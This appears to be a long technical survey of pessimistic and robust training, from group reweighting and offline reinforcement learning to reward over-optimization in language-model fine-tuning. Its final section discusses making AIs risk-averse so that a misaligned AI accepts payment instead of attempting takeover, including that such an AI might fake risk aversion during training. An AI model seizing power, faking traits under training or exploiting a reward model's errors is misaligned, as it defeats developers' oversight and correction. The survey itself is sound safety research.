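With standard regularization, the worst-group objective made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rarest groups, so the average and worst-group training losses were both close to zero and minimizing one had nearly the same effect as minimizing the other. The networks failed on rare groups in the test because they had memorized the few training examples of those groups. On Waterbirds, the worst-group objective did help, by 17 percentage points, although Sagawa and colleagues treat it as the same case.

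A strongly regularized network can't fit every training example perfectly. Under the average objective it fits the rare group poorly, and the worst-group objective counteracts this. Regularization alone doesn't explain the gain, because adding it under the average objective lowered the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. Combining strong regularization with the worst-group objective gave the highest worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. The kind of regularization also matters, since a stronger penalty on large weights did not help on MultiNLI.

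Sagawa and colleagues tested the practice explanation too, by training on the average objective while sampling every group equally often. They tried the same range of penalties for each method and chose the best settings on separate validation data. The worst-group accuracies were as follows:

| Dataset | Average objective | Equal sampling | Worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
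| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the worst-group method's gain. The worst-group method also had an extra setting that favours small groups, which may account for some of its remaining lead. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did not help. Group size predicts difficulty poorly there, and the worst-group method can adjust its weights when a group proves harder or easier than expected.

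Even ideal fixed weights might not match a worst-case objective. Sagawa and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, but they may not exist for other losses. In a two-example illustration, the highest loss was 0.6 for the worst-case solution and 1.0 for the solution to every weighted average. The best compromise between the examples can lie on a ridge between two valleys, and minimizing any fixed average leads down into one of them.

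*STaR-DRO* (April 2026) applied a related reweighting method to a language model with 3 billion parameters. Stronger regularization narrowed the range of validation losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29, which again indicates that reweighting and regularization work together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) compared group DRO with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on a small balanced dataset. Group DRO generally corrected the errors better with the same number of examples from rare groups, but it also retrained more of the network, so the difference may not come from its objective. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about half of the rare examples but lowered accuracy on the common ones.

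### Why extra weight can fade

Worst-case methods that reweight examples depend on those weights having a lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton gave some classes up to 256 times the weight of others. The weights strongly affected the network early in training, but the effect then faded, and for most ratios the final network was indistinguishable from one trained without reweighting. Penalizing large network parameters restored part of the effect, while dropout, a form of regularization that randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading.

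Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a broad version of this result, where ERM means ordinary training on the average loss. The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss:

1. Each update changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. The weights alter how much of each input the update adds, but the total change is always some combination of those inputs.
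3. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination makes the model fit every example.
4. Every weighting that drives the training error to zero must therefore end at the same model.

The proof also extends to very wide neural networks and to example weights that change during training, provided the weights eventually settle at positive values. Regularization helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse, which agrees with the results on CelebA and MultiNLI.

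Classification usually uses a different loss, cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analysed why weights lose their effect there too once the network separates the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss. Suppose an example is a distance m on the correct side of the boundary and its loss is e^(−m), which is similar to cross-entropy. Multiplying its weight by 100 then changes the updates as much as reducing m by ln 100, or about 4.6, which is a large change when m is 5 but negligible once m reaches 1,000. If the loss is 1/m instead, the same extra weight is equivalent to dividing m by 10, however large m is. In their experiments, a loss of this kind raised test accuracy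 by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. Weighting can therefore still help when a network fits its training data perfectly.

These results apply only partly to agents. A hopper that keeps collecting new episodes on varied floors rarely achieves the best possible return on every floor, so extra weight on slippery floors can keep affecting what it learns. The theory is more relevant to offline learning, where a large network trains repeatedly on the same data. It is also relevant when one policy can be optimal everywhere, as in the cheese mazes. That policy maximizes both the average and worst-case objectives, so the weights can matter only because training stops before reaching it.

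### The survival instinct

The case for caution starts with an experiment in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline agents on standard datasets after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. None of these labels rewards a hopper for staying upright. The table gives the average number of steps that agents lasted, out of a maximum of 1,000, after training on data from a medium-quality hopper policy. ATAC and PSPI are offline methods with mathematical guarantees of pessimism. The Decision Transformer learns to continue recorded sequences and has no pessimistic component.

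| Method | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 808 | 1000 | 999 | 998 |
| PSPI | 907 | 898 | 993 | 908 |
| CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| IQL | 571 | 539 | 595 | 631 |
| Decision Transformer | 630 | 641 | 639 | 633 |

The policy that produced the data lasted 457 steps on average, and behavioural cloning lasted 541. ATAC therefore kept the hopper upright longer than either, even though it was trained on rewards that were useless or worse.

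Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and the way the data were collected. They had removed the recorded falls from the datasets with false rewards, so a hopper that falls leaves the data, and a pessimistic method assigns a very low value to anything outside the data. If each upright step has a false reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, staying up forever is worth −100. A method that estimates leaving the data could be worth −200 will still keep the hopper up. They proved that sufficiently pessimistic methods behave as if they were maximizing the recorded reward under the constraint of never leaving the data. Behavioural cloning doesn't account for later consequences, so it can copy a recorded action that leads out of the data several steps later.

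The effect depends on the data as much as on pessimism. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data does not favour good behaviour, and agents trained with false rewards usually did no better than cloning. More varied data also weakened the effect on the hopper, because there were more ways to stay within the data without moving well. Removing the falls from the data also mattered. With true rewards and data from a random hopper policy, ATAC lasted 79 steps when the falls were included and 567 when they were removed.

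Pessimism alone also doesn't explain how long the agents lasted. On the random-policy data, where the recorded episodes averaged 22 steps, the Decision Transformer lasted about 240 with zero rewards. CQL, which is pessimistic, sometimes failed completely. On expert hopper data, CQL lasted 907 steps in its normal setup and 19 with zero rewards. The false rewards were probably not the cause, since it lasted only 18 steps with true rewards once the falls were removed. Li and colleagues also chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and each kind of false reward by checking scores in the real environment, so the true reward still had some influence.

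A survival instinct in this sense is a tendency to avoid unfamiliar states, which is different from recognizing them. Training makes the policy seldom leave the data, but the method does not check at deployment whether the current state is familiar. If a push or a slippery floor takes the hopper outside the data, the theorem no longer applies to what it does next. Li and colleagues tested locomotion only in the environment that produced the data. In separate tasks where a robot arm had to reach goals absent from the data, ATAC and PSPI with false rewards generally matched or beat cloning. This is a mild shift, and the experiment did not measure whether the arm behaved more carefully when the goal was new.

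### Outputs that drift to a safe default

Work on prediction gives better evidence of a response to unfamiliarity. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that neural networks' outputs often drift towards a constant when inputs are unfamiliar, rather than becoming arbitrary and overconfident as researchers often assume. The constant is close to the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern appeared in eight image and text datasets, and it was stronger when the test data were easier to tell apart from the training data.

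During training, each layer of the network becomes sensitive to a limited set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, without any explicit check for familiarity. The output then depends mainly on the network's biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant answer.

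A designer can choose rewards so that the constant prediction leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues gave a network that labels images 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same label earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. On unfamiliar images, a network trained to predict the points for each option therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. This network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which drifts towards class frequencies, almost never abstained. The two earned similar scores on familiar images, but the first network's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

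This meets the definition of caution, since behaviour becomes safer specifically when the input is unfamiliar. However, the network was trained to minimize average squared error, which is not a pessimistic objective. The caution came from its predictions and from the option to abstain. The effect did not hold for images deliberately altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues left multi-step tasks for later work.

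An agent's default could just as easily be dangerous. Suppose that in training, overtaking earned a car an average reward of 0.5 and staying behind earned 0. A network that drifts towards those averages will overtake when the road looks unfamiliar. Pessimistic training might help by changing the default. If the worst tenth of overtaking attempts averaged −5, a network trained to predict that figure would default to staying behind. Pessimism would then make the agent more cautious, but the image experiments do not test this.

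### Asking for help

Abstaining is useful only if someone else can take over, so a natural extension is to let the agent ask for help. Suppose the labelling program can ask a person who always knows the answer, with a penalty of 0.3 for asking. Asking is then worth 0.7. If the program's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − 4(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only when p is above 94%. On unfamiliar images, it asks by default, because answering is worth −3.5 on average, well below 0.7.

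Now suppose the program maximizes its 10% CVaR instead. Asking is still worth 0.7, because its payoff is certain. Answering is worth 1 − 50(1 − p) when p is at least 90%, so the threshold rises to 99.4%. Pessimism makes the program ask more often, but it raises the threshold equally for familiar and unfamiliar images. A program that is 97% sure of an ordinary image now asks for help unnecessarily. It still asks more often about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones only if it is less confident on them, and the CVaR objective doesn't ensure that.

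The number of requests for help is therefore a poor measure of caution. A better measure is how much more often the agent asks in unfamiliar situations than in equally difficult familiar ones. Timing also matters for an agent that acts over many steps. A hopper that asks for help after it has begun to fall may have recognized the danger, but too late for anyone to help.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

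An experiment could test all three explanations with a hopper that can take long strides, take short strides or stop and ask for help. Training would vary friction from 0.5 to 1.1. The hopper would also sense the colour of the floor, which would stay the same throughout training. There would be five groups of agents:

- Average objective: domain randomization.
- Worst-case objective: the same floors, with more weight on bad cases.
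- Matched practice: the average objective, with each friction coming up as often as it counted in the worst-case group's training.
- Matched penalty: the average objective on the original floors, with an entropy bonus large enough to make the policy as random as the worst-case group's.
- Practice and penalty together.

All the groups would need the same amount of data per update, because EPOpt's larger batches may explain some of its apparent gains. The researchers would choose every setting using only frictions from the training range. They would then test the agents on a floor with a friction of 0.3, and on an unfamiliar but harmless floor with a friction of 0.9 and a new colour.

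| Source of the gain | Result on the slippery floor | Result on the harmless floor in a new colour |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | matched practice does as well as the worst-case objective | strides stay as they were |
| Regularization | the matched penalty does as well as the worst-case objective | strides stay as they were |
| Practice and regularization combined | only the group with both does as well | strides stay as they were |
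| Caution | no other group does as well | the worst-case group shortens its strides or asks for help more than the others |

Agents could have learned to take short strides on slippery floors by training on other slippery floors, so the test needs the harmless floor as well. It also needs the comparison with the other groups, because any network might drift towards a default behaviour when the colour changes.

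Sagawa and colleagues come closest to the full design. They compared average, reweighted and worst-group training across the same range of penalties, and their results favour practice combined with regularization. But they studied classifiers, and every group in the test also appeared in training, so caution had no role. In a study of agents, Kim and Sreenath compared the average and worst-case groups directly, with reweighting switched off. The worst-case objective did better, but they matched neither the penalty nor the practice. The cheese mazes come close to a test of matched practice, since agents trained with domain randomization also learned the right goal once distinguishing levels were common enough.

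Results with generic penalties conflict. Eysenbach and Levine found that an entropy bonus could rival training against an opponent when a robot's mass changed. Qu and colleagues found that varying such a bonus did not produce reliable cooperation with new partners, whereas risk-averse training did. One plausible reason is that random movement gives a robot several ways to complete its task but does not stop an agent from leaving the work to its partner. The experiments on symmetric pessimism also suggest that a penalty helps most when it matches the structure of the task, which a generic penalty does only by chance. A test for caution should measure how behaviour changes as inputs become less familiar. The image-labelling experiment does this, but it has no pessimistically trained group for comparison.

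## Pessimistic reward estimates in language-model fine-tuning

A language model is a policy too, since it responds to a prompt by choosing an answer. Developers commonly tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the model to imitate good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Finally, an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model until its answers score highly under the reward model. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

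*exp r(a) / [exp r(a) + exp r(b)],*

where r is the score that the reward model has to learn.

The reward model is fairly accurate for answers like the ones people compared. Tuning moves the language model towards other answers and favours those the reward model scores too highly. This is the same overestimation problem as in offline learning, because nobody judges the new answers. The score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

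Most of the remedies below therefore apply pessimism to reward estimates. They address the distribution shift that training itself causes, not the shift to prompts or users that training never included.

### Several reward models instead of one

One remedy is to train k reward models and combine their scores R₁ to R_k. Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023):

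- Mean: the average of the k scores.
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores.
- Variance-penalized mean: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap from dripping, and three reward models score three possible answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct instructions | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
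| Off-topic flattery | 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Long list that omits the key step | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Of the first two answers, the flattery has the higher mean score because one reward model badly overrates it, while the instructions score higher under both pessimistic rules. But the long list scores highest under all three rules. The reward models give it similar scores, so the spread of those scores doesn't reveal that all the models are wrong.

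To show that pessimism itself helps, a pessimistic rule has to outperform the mean of several reward models' estimates, not just a single reward model. The mean is the control here, as domain randomization was for robots.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges. It labelled the training comparisons for five much smaller reward models and later measured the true quality of the answers. In a best-of-n test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the program returned the highest-scoring one. The mean and the two pessimistic rules all improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, the gain rose to as much as 75%. Much of the gain thus came from using several models, but only the pessimistic rules prevented over-optimization when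 the labels were noisy.

During PPO tuning of the language model, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for departing from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization required a penalty weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

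Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using real human preferences. Their reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about the answers that tuning produced. Two reward models pretrained on general text from different random seeds chose different best answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds worked best. In a summarization task, answers chosen by the mean score of five such models beat the original language model's answers 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that differed only in their later training on preferences, and 85.3% for a single model.

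Here, pessimistic rules improved little on the mean of the reward models' scores, which usually performed best or nearly best. Taking the minimum was generally worse, although the conservative rules did slightly better with small reward models on the summarization task. Training reward models on pairs of answers also creates a problem for these rules. Adding 5 to all of one model's scores for a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, but its score will then almost never be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss to keep the scores centred near zero.

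They also found errors like the long list in the example. About 8% of the answers in the human data for a helpful assistant were in list form, but after tuning with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these changes. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The synthetic judge may have hidden some of this problem in the earlier study.

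Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three separate outputs and got about the same quality as with three full reward models. Models that share most of their parameters may also make more of the same errors.

### Penalties for leaving the original model

The standard safeguard in RLHF is a penalty on the KL divergence between the tuned model π and the original model π₀. For a given prompt, the objective is

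*maximize over π the average score under π − β D(π‖π₀),*

and the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that this penalty is too weak, because the exponential can turn a very rare answer into the usual one. They recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence,

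*χ²(π‖π₀) = ½ × the average under π₀ of [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1]².*

The best policy is then

*π(a) = π₀(a) × max{0, (r(a) − c)/β},*

with c chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. The table shows how often the tuned model will give that answer, depending on whether the original model gave it once in 1,000 attempts or once in ten.

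| Penalty | Originally 0.1% | Originally 10% |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 96% | almost 100% |
| KL, β = 0.415 | 1.1% | 55% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 1.1% | 100% |

A stronger KL penalty also holds back the rare answer, but at the cost of holding back the common one, for which the reward model had far more evidence. The chi-squared penalty distinguishes between them. Its justification is a short application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

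*average error under π ≤ √[(1 + 2χ²(π‖π₀)) × average squared error under π₀].*

The penalty therefore limits how inaccurate the reward model can become as the policy changes. The resulting guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, as in the theory of Jin, Yang and Wang.

Huang and colleagues applied the idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO treats β ln(π/π₀) as the score of an answer and trains the language model to make these scores predict people's choices. Their version, χPO, replaces ln(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀), which combines the two penalties. They tested DPO and χPO on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter language model and used GPT-4o to judge how often the summaries beat a baseline.

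| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings (first row), the two methods performed about equally well. χPO mainly prevented damage from training too long or with too small a penalty. But at the same β, χPO penalizes departures from the reference model more heavily than DPO does, and the experiment included no DPO runs with β above 0.05. So some of χPO's advantage may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form, although the paper also includes a constructed case in which DPO does badly at every β.

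### Pessimism when choosing an answer

The same penalty can work without fine-tuning the model. In best-of-n, a larger n raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the quality of the chosen answer can deteriorate as n grows. Their alternative samples n answers, uses them to estimate c, and then accepts answers at random with probability proportional to max{0, (r − c)/β}. This makes the number of samples and the degree of pessimism separate settings. For a fixed β, drawing more samples does not lower the guaranteed quality.

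They tested this with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 8,192 samples and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across the three benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison favoured pessimism because they used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n, although a smaller n might have done better.

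Other researchers have since looked for a compromise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes settings such as the number of samples so that optimization stops before quality declines, and reports clear gains over standard best-of-n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats best-of-n as optimistic and the chi-squared rule as pessimistic, and proposes a method that falls between them.

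### Worst-case preferences

A further group of methods puts an uncertainty set around the preferences themselves. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (2026), Ahmed, Wang and Wang let the true score of each answer lie anywhere within κ(a) of its estimate. The worst case is then simply r(a) − κ(a), so the best policy is

*π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp{[r(a) − κ(a)]/β}.*

The margin κ is larger for answers that people rarely compared with others. If β = 0.1 and an answer's margin is 0.2 larger than its rival's, the adjustment divides the odds of the model producing that answer rather than its rival by exp(2), or about 7. A developer can also use the formula to adjust an existing DPO model without retraining it.

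In a grid world with safe and risky actions, the researchers doubled the randomness of the environment for the test. The robust policy earned 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. The uncertainty set covered only errors in the reward, yet the policy also did better under the added randomness, perhaps because the risky actions were also the ones with few comparisons. On a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustment widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers from 22.0 to 23.1. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 58%, so the experiment shows no practical benefit for language.

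*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses a change in what people want. Its objective is

*minimize over π the maximum, over all preference data q within a chosen distance of the training data, of the average DPO loss under q.*

One version measures the distance between distributions by KL divergence, and the other by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the reward used for evaluation differed from the one the training preferences were based on, ordinary DPO performed worse than before, and both robust versions did better than it across several tasks.

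Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, argue that such methods overlook the structure of real shifts. New users may belong to different groups, write different prompts and judge the same answers differently. Jian and Yang's objective limits each kind of change separately. For changes in groups, it gives more weight to the group on which the model does worst, as Sagawa and colleagues did for images. A developer still has to choose the three limits without data from the new users.

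### Training on the worst-scoring answers

Risk-averse fine-tuning takes the reward model's scores as correct and guards against low rewards on difficult prompts. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024) replaced the average reward in RLHF with its CVaR. Their algorithm follows the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues. It starts by learning from every answer in a batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction, for instance 40 out of 100.

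The tasks were to continue a film review in a positive tone and to continue Wikipedia comments and other web text without toxic language. Some of the opening passages were very negative or abusive. The table gives the average scores of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the worst test prompts. Automatic classifiers assigned the scores, and higher is better.

| Task | Original model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
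|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Other web text | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are large compared with the variation across three training runs, but the gain on film reviews is less certain. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a single run improved the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

Chaudhary and colleagues also report better results than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, with the largest advantage on the worst ones. The overall gain is surprising because ordinary RLHF is designed to maximize average reward. It may have stopped short of that maximum, or the risk-averse model may have earned more reward by departing further from the original model, which the RLHF objective penalizes. A slight loss of fluency is consistent with the second explanation. Perplexity, a measure of how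 poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on film reviews. The experiment also didn't include a model trained more often on hard prompts with the average objective, so extra practice on those prompts could explain the gain.

### New prompts or only a faulty reward

These studies use the word "robust" for several different things. The table shows what changed between training and testing in the main language-model experiments.

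| Study | Change at test time | What the method guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | none beyond the model's own new answers | faulty reward |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | none beyond the model's own new answers | faulty reward |
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues | none beyond the model's own new answers | faulty reward |
| Huang, Block and colleagues | more samples per prompt, with no tuning | faulty reward |
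| Ahmed and colleagues, language model | none | thin or noisy preference data |
| *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | a different reward | changed preferences |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | unseen prompts from the same datasets | hard prompts |

Unseen prompts from the same datasets, even the hardest ones, count as interpolation. None of these experiments tuned a model on one task and tested it on another. There is little reason to expect the distance penalties to help in that case, because they keep the model close to its original behaviour, which may itself be poor on an unfamiliar task.

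An ensemble of reward models could produce caution in the strict sense if a program used it to choose among answers to every new prompt, because disagreement would then shift the choice towards answers that all the models score highly. But after fine-tuning, the language model normally runs without the reward models, so their disagreement about a new prompt can't affect its answer.

### Why reasoning models may need to seek risk

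Researchers who train language models to solve mathematical problems have recently argued for seeking risk instead of avoiding it. In this work the reward usually comes from a program that gives 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that such rewards make learning difficult because intermediate steps earn nothing, so the model has to find a complete solution by chance before it can learn from it. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a pretrained model strongly favors a few ways of answering at the start. To get the model to try others, it proposes a risk-seeking objective, which gives extra weight to the best outcomes.

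A common measure of exploration is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.*

Suppose model A always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while model B solves them 80% and 10% of the time. Model A has the better average on a single attempt, 50% against 45%. With eight attempts per problem, model A still solves half of them, while model B solves 78% on average. Model B also produces some correct solutions to the second problem, which further training can use.

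Chaudhary and colleagues' method would be a poor choice here because it would discard the rare successes, as CVaR training did in simulators. Maximizing pass@k stops making single attempts more reliable once the model solves a problem often. At k = 8, a small improvement in the single-attempt success rate p raises pass@8 by about 7.5 times that improvement when p is 1%, but by almost nothing when p is 90%. The risk-sensitive method retains some incentive to improve on problems the model already solves often, so it better balances performance on single attempts with performance over many.

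*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also found that most methods favour what already works and then stop improving. Its entropy-based bonus, which rewards longer and deeper chains of reasoning, raised pass@k even for very large k. *SPS* (2026) defines exploration as raising the probability of correct solutions that the original model would rarely produce. The chi-squared penalty is designed to suppress such rare answers.

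Pessimistic and risk-seeking objectives can both be right because the rewards they use differ in reliability. When a learned reward model gives an unusual answer a very high score, the score may well be an error, and searching more answers turns up more such errors. When a program checks a numerical answer against the correct one, a high score is much better evidence that an unusual solution is good. Even then, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a risk-seeking objective would reinforce that reasoning too.

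The choice between optimism and pessimism also depends on the consequences of failure. Even many wrong attempts at a training problem waste only computing time, but a single abusive reply to a user can do harm. Training can combine the two approaches by concentrating on the prompts a model handles worst and giving extra weight to its best attempts at each.

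## Language models trained to be risk-averse about resources

The fine-tuning methods in the previous section are pessimistic about reward. Other work tries to make the model itself averse to gambling with resources such as money and computing time. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for this in *Risk-Averse AIs*, a Forethought report from June 2026. They worry that future AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and may try to seize power to achieve them. A risk-averse AI might accept a modest payment instead.

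Most of the training described here teaches a model to imitate risk-averse answers. It gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, so it is not pessimistic in the earlier sense. But the proposal depends on generalization, because developers can train only on small gambles and the choice that matters has far higher stakes.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer more than half the universe to buy its cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want AIs for which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, the attitude that made a 50/50 bet on $100 worth about $38:

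*utility of wealth w = 1 − exp(−αw), with α = 0.01 per dollar as an example.*

This utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5 if a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose the AI sees a 51% chance that people will honour a promise of $x. Cooperation is then worth 0.51 × [1 − exp(−0.01x)], which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. In general, the payment has to exceed

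*−(1/α) ln(1 − chance that rebellion succeeds / chance of payment).*

With a 90% chance of payment, $81 would be enough. But if rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay, no sum is enough. For an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, $394 today is worth the same as a wage of about ten cents a day.

The degree of aversion can vary widely. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would rise to $3.94 million, which a developer might still afford for a very capable system. With too much aversion, such as α = 0.1, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

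### Objections and replies

One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* argued that people may be better off with risk-neutral AIs. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover that would probably fail, and the failure would warn everyone, while a risk-averse AI might take payments and wait until it was almost sure to win. Thornley replied that even a risk-neutral AI would need a real chance of success before it tried, that many failed attempts would leave ambiguous evidence, and that developers could instead pay risk-averse AIs to reveal their misalignment. The critic still expected a failed takeover to convince more people than evidence from a deal, but would probably choose risk-averse AIs.

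Another critic objected that important work, such as running a large company or solving the alignment problem, requires taking risks, and that payment buys only work whose quality the buyer can measure. Thornley and MacAskill answer the first objection by saying that the AI should be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge fund traders are usually risk-averse with their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take risks with the fund's. For the second, they suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. At a 10% discount rate, the $394 payment in the example becomes about $633 if delayed five years.

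They accept that deals will not restrain an AI that is almost certain of winning, but they hope that weaker AIs will come first and help align the stronger ones.

The hardest disagreement is about generalization. A misaligned AI might fake risk aversion during training, or it might become so cautious that it takes no risks at all, including the risk of making a deal. Thornley is not confident that the training would generalize, but gives reasons to try it. When a gamble's payoffs and probabilities are stated, trainers can calculate the right answer and reward it accurately. The training also doesn't have to be precise, since an AI only has to prefer likely modest payments to less likely conquest. Another worry, noted in the proposal, is that training for risk aversion could also produce other traits, such as timidity.

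### Risk attitudes without special training

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how current models choose before any training for this purpose. In one test, a model chose between a sure sum and a 50/50 gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its average. The researchers varied the sure sum to find the model's certainty equivalent, the amount it valued as much as the gamble. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent fell below the gamble's average payoff, alongside the figure calculated for the target attitude.

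| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | neutral | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Target with α = 0.01 | about 1% | 50% |

The four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose, as they should under the proposal, but they remained far from the target. (The largest possible gap is 50% for an agent that prefers more money to less, because the gamble always pays at least half its average.) A test at small stakes would also have been misleading about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral at $10.

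Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the models become more cautious as the stakes rise. The models may be reproducing human habits, or alignment training may have made them careful. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) offer some support for the second explanation in *AI as Decision-Maker*. They found, across 50 models, that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion.

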